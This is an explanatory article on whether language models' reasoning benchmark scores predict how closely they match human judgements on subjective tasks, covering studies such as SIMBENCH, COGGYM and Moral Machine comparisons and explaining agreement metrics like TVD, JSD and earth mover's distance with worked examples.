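# Do reasoning benchmark scores predict agreement with human judgement on subjective tasks?

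## What is being compared, and how is agreement with people scored?

Developers compare language models largely by testing them. One kind of test, the *reasoning benchmark*, is a fixed set of problems, usually in mathematics, science or programming, with answers that anyone can check. People also ask language models questions that have no checkable answers, such as whether a comment is offensive, whether a short story is good, or whether it was wrong to break a promise. The natural way to score a model's answers to these questions is to compare them with people's answers. Researchers disagree about whether the models that score highest on reasoning benchmarks also agree most with people, partly because studies measure different things under the same name.

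Two items show why the measures differ. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) reprints a question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The task is to find the characteristic of the ring 2Z, the set of even integers. The characteristic of a ring is the smallest positive number n such that adding up n copies of any element gives zero, or 0 if no such n exists. Adding 2s together never gives zero, so the answer is 0. Someone who picks "2" from the options has made a mistake, and would probably admit it on seeing the definition.

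*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict people's answers, includes a version of the trolley problem. A train is about to kill five people, and flipping a switch would send it down a side track where it would kill two. Should one flip the switch? No definition settles this, and a person who leaves the switch alone has not misread anything. Some philosophers hold that the question still has a true answer, but even if they are right, nobody has an answer key to mark against. An examiner can instead use a record of how many people chose each option.

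The trolley question is a *subjective task*, meaning one on which informed people can reasonably give different answers, so there is no answer key apart from what people say. *Human agreement* is how closely a model's answers match those of a stated group of people on the same items, by a stated metric. Hu and colleagues also include some factual questions among their 20 datasets. The target there is still what people answered, errors included, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 50 language models on 258 cognitive science experiments, some about how much blame a person deserves and others about how physical objects behave. A total score on either collection therefore covers much besides subjective tasks.

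The leading models have little left to gain on the benchmarks themselves. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model of that name scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97.6% on the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company has since presented newer models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Only a few model generations earlier, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a record of 38% on the first version of Tier 4.

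Near-perfect scores are hard to correlate with anything else because they vary so little. All six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, so a correlation computed over these models alone would depend on differences of a point or two. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a firm that ranks models, now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy evaluations, together with MATH-500, AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro. Models can still score low on harder mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave models 68 problems that no mathematician had solved, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

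How a model gets good at such examinations also matters to this question. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting *base model* continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow requests. All later training is called *post-training*, and it usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests paired with good replies. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare replies, developers typically fit a second model to those preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards replies that score well. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its final answer with the answer key, and training makes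 whatever led to correct answers more likely.

A *reasoning model* is a model trained, commonly with RLVR, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Some models have a *thinking mode*, a setting that turns these steps on or off. Because RLVR needs an answer key, its rewards come from questions like the one about the ring, and it does not directly reward a model for predicting how people would answer the one about the train.

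Agreement with people matters because models already do jobs that depend on human judgement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, point out that language models replace people in classifying text, choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and grading the output of other models. A model that does this grading is called an *LLM judge*. A moderation system may use a model to decide which posts to remove. When a model's preferences serve as the reward in further training, any mismatch with human taste passes into the next model. Hu and colleagues consider survey research, where a model that could stand in for respondents would save much time and money. If benchmark scores predicted agreement, one could choose a model for any of these jobs by taking the one with the highest score.

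### Three questions that sound like one

One way to test whether better reasoners agree more with people is to compare different models. A researcher collects a benchmark score and an agreement score for each model, then computes the correlation between them. Hu and colleagues do this for eight models and five benchmarks. The result helps a buyer who has only benchmark scores, but it is weak evidence about causes, because models with high scores also tend to be larger and newer, and to have been trained on more text.

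Researchers can also compare models by size, checking whether agreement rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The cleanest comparisons stay within one family, such as the Qwen2.5 models, which Hu and colleagues test from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Companies often keep the parameter counts of their commercial models private, so this evidence comes mostly from models whose weights are public. Because larger models are often newer, Wu and colleagues fit a regression with both the logarithm of the parameter count and the release date as predictors, to estimate the contribution of each with the other held fixed.

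Other comparisons test how reasoning itself affects an otherwise similar model. Hu and colleagues use the tightest design, changing only one setting. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet once without reasoning and once with a 4,000-token allowance for it. Ni and colleagues use a looser design, comparing models that share a base but had different post-training. For example, they compare DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which they treat as an RLVR model, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they treat as an RLHF model. These two models differ in more than one respect, though, and the first learned from the written output of a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than through RLVR directly.

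These questions can have different answers. Suppose that a model's size raises both its reasoning scores and its agreement with people, while longer thinking raises only its reasoning scores. The two scores will then rise together across a mixed set of models, but turning thinking on in any one of them won't improve agreement. Hu and colleagues report results consistent with this, finding both a strong correlation between agreement and some benchmarks and no meaningful benefit from extra reasoning. The correlation is therefore evidence about which model to choose, rather than about whether to turn thinking on.

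### Whose answers, and by what measure?

The simplest human target to compare a model with is the *majority label*, the answer that most raters gave. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model gives that answer. Ni and colleagues use a related measure, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of two shares. For hate speech, these are the share of comments flagged by the model that people also flag, and the share of comments flagged by people that the model also flags. Both measures treat a comment that 51% of raters call hateful the same as one that 99% do, which is acceptable for some purposes but discards most of what the raters said.

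Where people answer on a scale, the target is often the *mean rating*. For each item, Wu and colleagues average the human answers and the answers from ten runs of the model, then compute R², the square of the Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages. For multiple-choice questions, they apply the same formula to the share of people, and the share of runs, that picked each option. An R² of 1 means that the model's averages fall on a straight line when plotted against the human ones, which can happen even if the two sets differ. If people assign blame of 20, 50 and 80 out of 100 to three characters, and a model assigns 50, 60 and 70, then R² is exactly 1, although the human ratings span 60 points and the model's span only 20. Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation, so a model that ranked the three characters in reverse could also score 1.

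The most demanding group target is the *response distribution*, the share of people that falls on each option. Write P for the human distribution, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and Q for the model's, with shares q₁, q₂ and so on. The *total variation distance* (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance between two answer distributions is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make them match. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap.

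A second family of measures comes from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and it has an awkward property: if a model gives no probability at all to an option that even a few people chose, the divergence is infinite. Hu and colleagues avoid it for this reason. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) repairs the fault by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

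JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With logarithms to base 2 it also runs from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues prefer TVD because its value reads directly as the size of an error. The choice between these two seems to matter little in practice, as they find a correlation of 0.92 between TVD and JSD. With a measure that looks only at the order in which the options rank, Spearman's rank correlation, TVD correlates at just −0.57. (The sign is negative because a good model has a low distance and a high correlation.)

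Neither TVD nor JSD takes account of the order of the options, which is a defect on rating scales. Suppose everyone rates a story 1 out of 5. A model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 5 both have a TVD of 1, the worst possible. The *earth mover's distance* (EMD) counts how far the answers must travel as well as how many must move. For k equally spaced points, and with F for the share of answers at or below a point, the normalised form is

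EMD(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(j) − F_Q(j)| / (k − 1), summed over the points j = 1 to k − 1

This gives 0.25 for the model that answers 2 and 1 for the model that answers 5. Wu and colleagues use EMD for continuous scales and JSD for categories, and report both as "normalised distribution divergence".

Sometimes it is useful to predict how much people disagree, regardless of which answer most of them favor. For example, a moderation team might want to send contested posts to a human. If a share p of raters answers yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. Ni and colleagues correlate this human variance, over many items, with the variance implied by the model's answers. Because 20% yes and 80% yes have the same variance, they also report the average absolute difference between the human and model shares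 of yes, which is the same as TVD for yes-or-no questions.

Another common measure of disagreement is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which researchers often divide by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. A 90/10 split has a normalised entropy of 0.47, and a 60/40 split has one of 0.97. People's answers spread over several options on a *high-entropy item*, while most people agree on a *low-entropy item*.

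Finally, the target may be one individual, such as an editor or a patient. The metric is then accuracy, or a correlation, over that person's own answers to many items. People do not always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect model of the person would not get a perfect score. Hu and colleagues say that most earlier work on simulating people aimed at individuals, whereas their own benchmark scores only groups. A group must also be specified, because the same model answer can be close to one group's answers and far from another's. One of their default populations is US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A separate part of the benchmark narrows the group by a single characteristic, such as being aged 30 to 49.

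### One item, scored several ways

The choice of target can reverse the order of two models on a single question. Suppose a question has two options and people split 60/40. Model A always gives the majority answer. Model B gives the majority answer 45% of the time and the minority answer 55% of the time. Then

TVD for A = ½(|0.60 − 1.00| + |0.40 − 0|) = 0.40

TVD for B = ½(|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15

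Hu and colleagues convert such distances into a score by comparing them with the distance of a uniform guess, which spreads its answers equally over the options:

S = 100 (1 − TVD(human, model) / mean TVD(human, uniform))

The mean in the denominator runs over all items in a dataset. A score of 100 is a perfect match, 0 is what the uniform guess gets on average, and a negative score is worse than the uniform guess's average. If the mean baseline is 0.25, A scores 100(1 − 1.6) = −60 and B scores 100(1 − 0.6) = 40. The table also includes the uniform guess as a third model.

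| Measure | A: always the majority answer | B: majority answer 45% of the time | Uniform guess: 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer is the majority answer | yes | no | tie |
| Chance of matching a randomly chosen person | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| TVD (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| JSD, base 2 (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| S, with a mean baseline of 0.25 | −60 | 40 | 60 |

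A is right and B is wrong by majority accuracy. A also does best at matching a person drawn at random from the group. It matches 60% of the time, while a second person drawn from the same group would match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But A represents the group's range of answers worst of the three, because it leaves out the 40% in the minority. Which model agrees more with people therefore depends on the use. A is the better choice for a single ruling that most people would accept, but a pollster who used A in place of respondents would report a 60/40 split as unanimity.

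The last column shows that a uniform guess, made with no knowledge of the question, scores well above both models on S. A uniform guess does badly on items where people agree and well on items where they split, but the baseline in S's denominator is an average over both kinds of item. With this item's own baseline, 0.10, B would score −50, A −300 and the uniform guess 0. Hu and colleagues do not use the item's own baseline because it is zero whenever people split exactly evenly, and the formula would then divide by zero. Averaging the baseline is reasonable when S is averaged over thousands of items, but a positive S on a contested item is no evidence of skill, because hedging alone produces one.

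The baseline of 0.25 is a round number for illustration. In the actual benchmark, the uniform guess has an average TVD of 0.335 on items about broad populations and 0.362 on items about narrower groups. With a baseline of 0.335, A would score −19 and B would score 55, so B still scores higher, but by less. The best of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested scored 40.8 overall.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

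Researchers get a distribution of human judgements by asking many people. A model is a single system, but they have three ways to get a distribution from it.

One method is to read *token probabilities*. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. If the options are labelled with single letters and the prompt stops where the letter should come, the probabilities of those letters form a distribution over the answers. Hu and colleagues use this method for base models and confirm that nearly all the probability falls on the letters, with a total as high as 0.98 even for a model with half a billion parameters. The method works badly after post-training. Every instruction-tuned model in their comparison scored lower this way than when it stated percentages, and many scored far below zero. The method is also a problem for reasoning models, because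 their first token begins a chain of intermediate steps rather than an answer.

*Repeated sampling* comes closest to a survey. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts the answers. Ni and colleagues draw ten samples per item, which takes little compute but gives only a coarse estimate. Even if a model's true tendency exactly matched the human split of 60/40, ten samples would miss that split by 0.12 on average through chance alone, which is not much better than model B. When Wu and colleagues sampled a model repeatedly, the answers hardly varied, so the distribution was far more sharply peaked than the human one.

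For that reason, Wu and colleagues use *stated percentages*, which means they ask the model directly for the distribution. Hu and colleagues do the same with their instruction-tuned models. They prompt the model to take the role of a group with certain characteristics and estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option, in whole numbers that add up to 100.

Two studies could test the same models on the same comments and rank them differently if one samples answers and scores the majority label while the other asks for percentages and scores their distance from the human distribution. Ni and colleagues compared stated percentages with sampling in 120 pairs of otherwise identical settings, across five datasets on hate speech, emotion and preferences between chatbot replies. On items where the raters were sharply divided, stated percentages were closer to the human distribution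 in 98.3% of the pairs. On a random selection of items, they tracked the amount of disagreement better in 95.0% of the pairs. But when the target was the majority label, they did better than sampling in only 28.3%.

Asking a model to state percentages also changes the task. Sampling collects the model's own answers, whereas stating percentages requires it to predict other people's. A model could correctly predict a 60/40 split and still give the majority answer every time it is asked to rule on the case itself. A survey company would care about the prediction, while users of a moderated website are affected by the rulings.

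The distinction also complicates comparisons between kinds of model. Hu and colleagues compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version by reading token probabilities from the first and asking the second for percentages. Using the method that suits each model is fair to both, but the gap between their scores then reflects the difference in method as well as in training.

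## Do models with higher reasoning scores match people's answers more closely?

Models with higher reasoning scores generally match people's answers more closely when the models compared differ widely in ability. Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between models' scores on MMLU-Pro and how well they predicted people's answers on SIMBENCH. That figure comes from only eight models, though, and the correlation with a mathematics test was about half as large.

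SIMBENCH consists mostly of subjective questions. Some concern what people would do in a moral dilemma or a gamble, some concern their opinions and personalities, and others call for a judgement, such as how funny a joke is. The main part has 7,167 items about broad populations, and 614 of these (about 9%) come from two collections of factual questions. The other part has 6,343 items, each pairing a survey question with a narrower group. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the two parts. A uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100.

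The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Claude's average total variation distance from the human distributions was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a uniform guess. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, including ten that scored below zero.

The scores behind these averages vary widely by kind of question. On OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions, the best models reach about 60. They do worse at predicting which gamble people will take or how people will decide a moral dilemma. On jokes, conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellian attitudes, even the best models often do worse than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training stops models from simulating unusual or objectionable views, an explanation that seems to fit conspiracy beliefs better than jokes. They correlated the benchmarks only with the overall SIMBENCH score,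 so the 0.94 correlation may not hold for jokes or moral dilemmas alone.

### What eight models can show

Hu and colleagues took the benchmark scores from developers' technical reports and public leaderboards, so they could include only eight of their 45 models. The table gives all five correlations. The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation that assumes a random sample. The eight models are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

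| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with SIMBENCH score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.94 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| IF-Eval | following instructions | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Chatbot Arena | how often people prefer a model's replies | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| OTIS AIME | competition mathematics | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.88 |

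Hu and colleagues conclude that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge than on narrow problem-solving. This is plausible because a model needs some knowledge of Latin America to predict how Latin Americans will answer a question about democracy, and such knowledge helps on MMLU-Pro but not in a mathematics competition. If they are right, "reasoning benchmark" is too broad a label to use when predicting agreement, because the test that comes closest to measuring reasoning without background knowledge predicts agreement worst.

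But with only eight models, the intervals overlap too much to establish that the correlations differ. The mathematics correlation could be zero or nearly as high as the one for MMLU-Pro. Hu and colleagues also did not hold model size constant, so MMLU-Pro scores may partly reflect size.

### Bigger models do better, but extra thinking adds little

Within model families, larger models tend to match people's answers more closely. Hu and colleagues report scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of −12.0 at 3 billion parameters, 6.4 at 7 billion, 20.8 at 14 billion, 23.8 at 32 billion and 27.6 at 72 billion. Scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models rise from −0.2 at 8 billion to 16.6 at 70 billion and 28.4 at 405 billion.

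Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the parameter count adds roughly the same number of points. The Qwen figures fit this only loosely. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 14 points, while the next fivefold increase added 7. Gemma 3 does no better at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion, and the base version of Llama 3.1 scores lower at 70 billion (1.2) than at 8 billion (4.1). The larger gains come after instruction tuning, which helps most on questions where people agree.

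The results for longer thinking are quite different. Hu and colleagues tested each of four models with more and less thinking. They varied the effort setting of OpenAI's o4-mini, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a reasoning allowance, and prompted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step.

| Model | Less thinking | More thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 27.8 | 29.0 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 | −1.3 |
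| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.9 | 33.2 | +0.3 |

All four scores changed by less than 1.5 points, and two of them fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes a model's predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb, but they did not test this. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, also scored more than five points higher than o4-mini, a reasoning model. OpenAI does not publish either model's size, so the difference could come from size rather than training, but it shows that being a reasoning model does not by itself bring a model's answers closer to people's.

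### COGGYM: two years of slow progress

SIMBENCH mostly measures whether a model can predict the spread of opinion, while Wu and colleagues mainly measure whether models give the same average judgement as people. The COGGYM experiments come from 100 published papers, and many of the experiments have no right answer. The 50 models date from April 2024 to April 2026 and received the same instructions, materials and response options as the human participants.

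In one experiment, a friend asks Fred whether his new laptop was expensive, and Fred says, "It cost $51." Participants then judge how likely various prices are. On average, people put only about 19% of their probability on exactly $51, and spread the rest over prices from $50 to $1,001, apparently allowing for rounding or a joke. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it. The models' reading is hardly a mistake, since Fred did say $51, but it isn't how people read the sentence. (Wu and colleagues chose this example because the models did badly on it.)

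Wu and colleagues estimated how well a model could do by measuring how well people agree with one another. They split each experiment's participants into two random halves, correlated the halves' average answers, and repeated this 100 times. Half a sample gives noisier averages than a whole one, so they corrected the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), and squared the result to compare it with a model's R². For example, if the halves correlate at 0.93, the corrected value is 0.96 and its square is 0.93.

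This reference is close to a *noise ceiling*, the highest agreement any model could show given how unreliable the human answers are, but it is slightly too low. A model that knew the true average for every item would be affected by noise in only one human sample instead of two, so it could reach an R² of about 0.96 where the reference is 0.93.

| Measure | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
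| R², best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R², human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| R², random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Distribution divergence, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distribution divergence, human reference | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distribution divergence, uniform guess | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

How close the models come to human answers depends on the measure. On text, the best R² covers about 60% of the distance from random answers to the human reference. The best distribution divergence covers about 78% of the distance from a uniform guess. The second measure uses the models' estimates of what percentage of a group gives each answer, so models seem better at predicting people's answers than at answering as people do.

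Gemini 3.1 Pro's R² of 0.43 on video is uncertain, because a separate table limited to experiments with enough individual responses to estimate human reliability puts it at 0.23. If both averages covered every eligible experiment, the 23 experiments included only in the first would have to average about 0.97, which is above the human reference. Gemini may have valid results for only some of them, or one of the figures may be wrong. Video tasks also test whether a model can follow what is happening on screen, so the text results are better evidence about subjective judgement.

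### Does newer mean closer?

The largest differences are again associated with model size. Among models with public weights, the correlation between R² on text and the logarithm of the parameter count is 0.81. In the Qwen3.5 family, R² rises from 0.08 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.30 at 4 billion and 0.49 at 35 billion.

Newer models also fit better on average, but mostly because they are larger. When Wu and colleagues put size and release date into one regression on open-weight models, size still predicted a better fit on text, images and video. Each later year of release was associated with an increase in R² of 0.010 on text (p = 0.64), 0.043 on images and 0.026 on video, and only the video effect was statistically significant.

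On text, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.2 have nearly the same R², at 0.52 and 0.51, each with a standard error of 0.03. On images, GPT-5.2 is clearly better, at 0.47 against 0.30 for GPT-4o. In Meta's Llama series, the newer and larger Llama 4 Maverick scores 0.40 on text, below the 0.48 of Llama 3.1 70B.

Over the same two years, scores on GPQA Diamond, MATH and the programming test HumanEval rose nearly to their maximum. Wu and colleagues plot these scores and the COGGYM results against release date, and the benchmark scores rise far more steeply. They do not give a rate for either trend, and a rate would be hard to interpret because one axis shows the percentage of correct answers and the other shows R². The remaining room for improvement is easier to compare, since the benchmarks have almost none left while the best model on text is still 0.34 below the human reference.

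That comparison concerns trends over time. Wu and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two kinds of score across models. They also ask whether models with reasoning turned on match people better, but their design cannot answer this. They used thinking mode wherever a model had one, so they tested no model both with and without it.

An experiment's topic is a limited guide to how closely a model will match people's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro does worst on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. But within each topic, it fits some experiments almost perfectly and others hardly better than chance, even when both come from the same paper. Where Gemini 3.1 Pro is far from the human answers, Claude Opus 4.7 usually is too, which suggests that the tasks themselves are difficult and that switching to another leading model would not help much.

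Noise in the human data doesn't explain most of the gap between models and people. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three of the 15, though, Gemini matched the original participants better than the new participants did. Memorising the papers doesn't seem to explain the models' successes either. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but how closely it recalled the title was not significantly related to how well it matched people. On the few experiments with an accuracy score, Wu and colleagues did not find that models diverge from people by being more accurate.

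### Opinions around the world

Models differ only slightly in how closely they match people's answers to surveys of values. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared eight models with people in 66 countries and regions. They chose 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews at least 1,000 people in each country, and asked the models to state a percentage for each option. Their alignment score is 1 minus the normalised earth mover's distance, averaged over the questions.

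GPT-5 came first with an average of 0.8621. Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 followed closely, and two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Aya-23, scored lowest. This fits the general pattern, although Liu and colleagues did not compare alignment with scores on any reasoning benchmark. The eight models also differ in age, size, maker and training, so we cannot tell which of these explains the ranking.

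A score of 0.86 is also less impressive than it looks, because the scale has no baseline. In an invented example where people split 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% over four ordered options, a uniform guess made without knowing the question would have an earth mover's distance of 0.10 and so an alignment of 0.90. Comparing 0.86 with the 40.8 on SIMBENCH therefore doesn't show that models understand national opinions twice as well as they understand people in general.

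In a more useful comparison, Liu and colleagues averaged the human answers across all countries and checked how close that average came to each country's own answers. For most countries, it was closer than DeepSeek-R1's answers were. DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in the United States best, scoring 0.897, and scored below 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar. Although it is a Chinese model, its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion.

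Wording the request differently can matter more than using a better model. The following figures are for opinion in China.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.795 | 0.817 |
| In Chinese | 0.853 | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| In English, asking the model to answer as someone from China | 0.825 | 0.895 | 0.828 | 0.863 |

With an English prompt, GPT-5 scores 0.020 higher than GPT-4. Switching the prompt to Chinese raises GPT-4's score by 0.037, to above GPT-5's English score. In Chinese, the four models score almost the same. But GPT-5 gains the most when the prompt names the country, so stronger models may be better at answering for a group when the prompt specifies which one.

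### Whether people like the replies

Some earlier research found strong links between benchmark scores and how much people liked the models' replies, which is a different kind of judgement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety measure general ability instead.

They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one capability score, the weighted combination of benchmark results that varies most across models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each supposed measure of safety.

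Two of those measures concern human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. Scores there had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, on which a language model grades conversations by criteria meant to reflect human preferences. Pairs of ability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, so MT-Bench tracked general ability at least as well as an ordinary ability benchmark would. The amount of computing used in training also correlated with both measures, at 0.62 for Chatbot Arena and 0.80 for MT-Bench.

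Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer could raise such scores just by building a more capable model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. The finding has limited relevance to subjective tasks. People who ask a factual question or want working code prefer the model that gets it right, so votes on such requests will favor more capable models, even those that can't tell what people find funny or fair.

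In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tried to predict human evaluations from benchmark scores. They had 2,104 people compare the replies of four Llama 2 chat models with those of GPT-3.5 in 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. They also ran the Llama models on 160 benchmarks. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human evaluations. A regression fitted to three of the models generally predicted people's ratings of the fourth well.

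However, ratings on safety and on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful replies tended to get worse as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering were unrelated to most benchmarks.

Four models are too few to support strong conclusions, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves warn against over-interpreting the predictions. The four share a design and training method and differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so any two scores that improve steadily with size will correlate. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and among 8,800 pairs of benchmarks and human evaluations, some could exceed that by chance. The result is good evidence that people prefer the larger Llama 2 models, but it can't show whether that is because of their reasoning ability or something else that came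 with size.

Later research has tested more models and compared their answers with people's answers directly. Chatbot Arena ratings have a correlation of 0.71 with SIMBENCH scores, which suggests that models whose replies people prefer also tend to be better at predicting people's answers. The ratings explain only about half of the variation in SIMBENCH scores.

### Why the correlation may not rank the best models

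Most buyers choose among a few leading models with similar scores, and the correlation among those models is likely to be much lower than 0.94. Choosing by score alone would be more sensible if the options included a model with half a billion parameters.

Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If agreement rises with benchmark score along a straight line, with some scatter from other factors, keeping only the high-scoring models doesn't change the slope or the width of the scatter. But the scores now differ less, so the scatter accounts for more of the remaining differences in agreement.

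To put a number on it, measure both quantities in units of their standard deviation over the full range of models. The slope of the line is then r, and the variance of the scatter is 1 − r². Let u be the standard deviation of benchmark scores in the narrower group, as a fraction of the one in the full range. In the narrower group, the line contributes a variance of r²u² and the scatter still contributes 1 − r². The new correlation is

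r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the leading models' scores were spread a tenth as widely, the MMLU-Pro correlation of r = 0.939 would fall to r′ = 0.0939 / √(0.118 + 0.009), or about 0.26. The table adds intermediate cases. Its last column gives the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher benchmark score also agrees more with people (a coin toss would give 50%), assuming both quantities follow a normal distribution.

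| Spread of scores, relative to the full range | Correlation | Chance that the higher-scoring model also agrees more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 58% |

Only the first correlation was measured; the other figures are calculated. With only eight models, the 0.26 could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.56. The formula also assumes that the relationship stays linear and the scatter stays even. The true correlation among the best models would be lower if agreement levels off there, and higher if the scatter narrows.

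The leading models seem hard to separate on COGGYM. On text, 13 of the 50 models have an R² between 0.49 and 0.53, with standard errors of about 0.03. They include GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which differ widely in age and presumably in reasoning ability. The leading models' order also depends on which experiments are included. When Wu and colleagues include only experiments with enough individual responses, Grok 4.3 moves from a tie with GPT-4o to first place, at 0.60, and GPT-5.2 passes GPT-4o by 0.55 to 0.51.

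The models rank differently again on how much their answers vary. When Wu and colleagues ran the same question repeatedly, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's did, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's only 10%. GPT-5.2 therefore comes closest to the variety of people's answers, although Gemini comes closest to their average judgement. The newest models in COGGYM date from April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so its results cannot show whether agreement improved with the latest jump in benchmark scores.

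## Does the answer change for moral judgements?

Larger models tend to make choices closer to people's in moral dilemmas, but reasoning benchmarks seem to be poor predictors of how well a model argues about a dilemma. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared models' choices with the public's and found that the gap narrows steadily but slowly as models grow. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models' arguments with criteria from experts in moral philosophy and found that neither size nor scores in mathematics, coding and general reasoning predict the quality of a model's moral reasoning.

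### From dilemmas to a distance

Takemoto's human data come from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people from 233 countries made 40 million decisions about a self-driving car that cannot avoid an accident. Each dilemma has two possible outcomes. For example, the car might stay on course and kill two elderly people who are crossing legally, or swerve and kill one young passenger. Takemoto generated 10,000 such dilemmas and asked each model to pick an outcome. Reasoning models, which take longer, answered only the first 5,000.

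The two groups in a dilemma may differ in several ways at once, so a single choice doesn't show which factor decided it. The dilemmas vary nine factors: age, gender, social status, fitness, species (humans or pets), the number of lives, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the car must swerve, and whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians. Averaging over thousands of dilemmas isolates the effect of each factor. The *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) of age is the probability of sparing a group when it is young minus the probability when it is elderly, averaged over the other factors. It is zero if age makes no difference. If a model spares the young group 75% of the time and the elderly group 25%, its AMCE for age is 0.5, which is about the human value.

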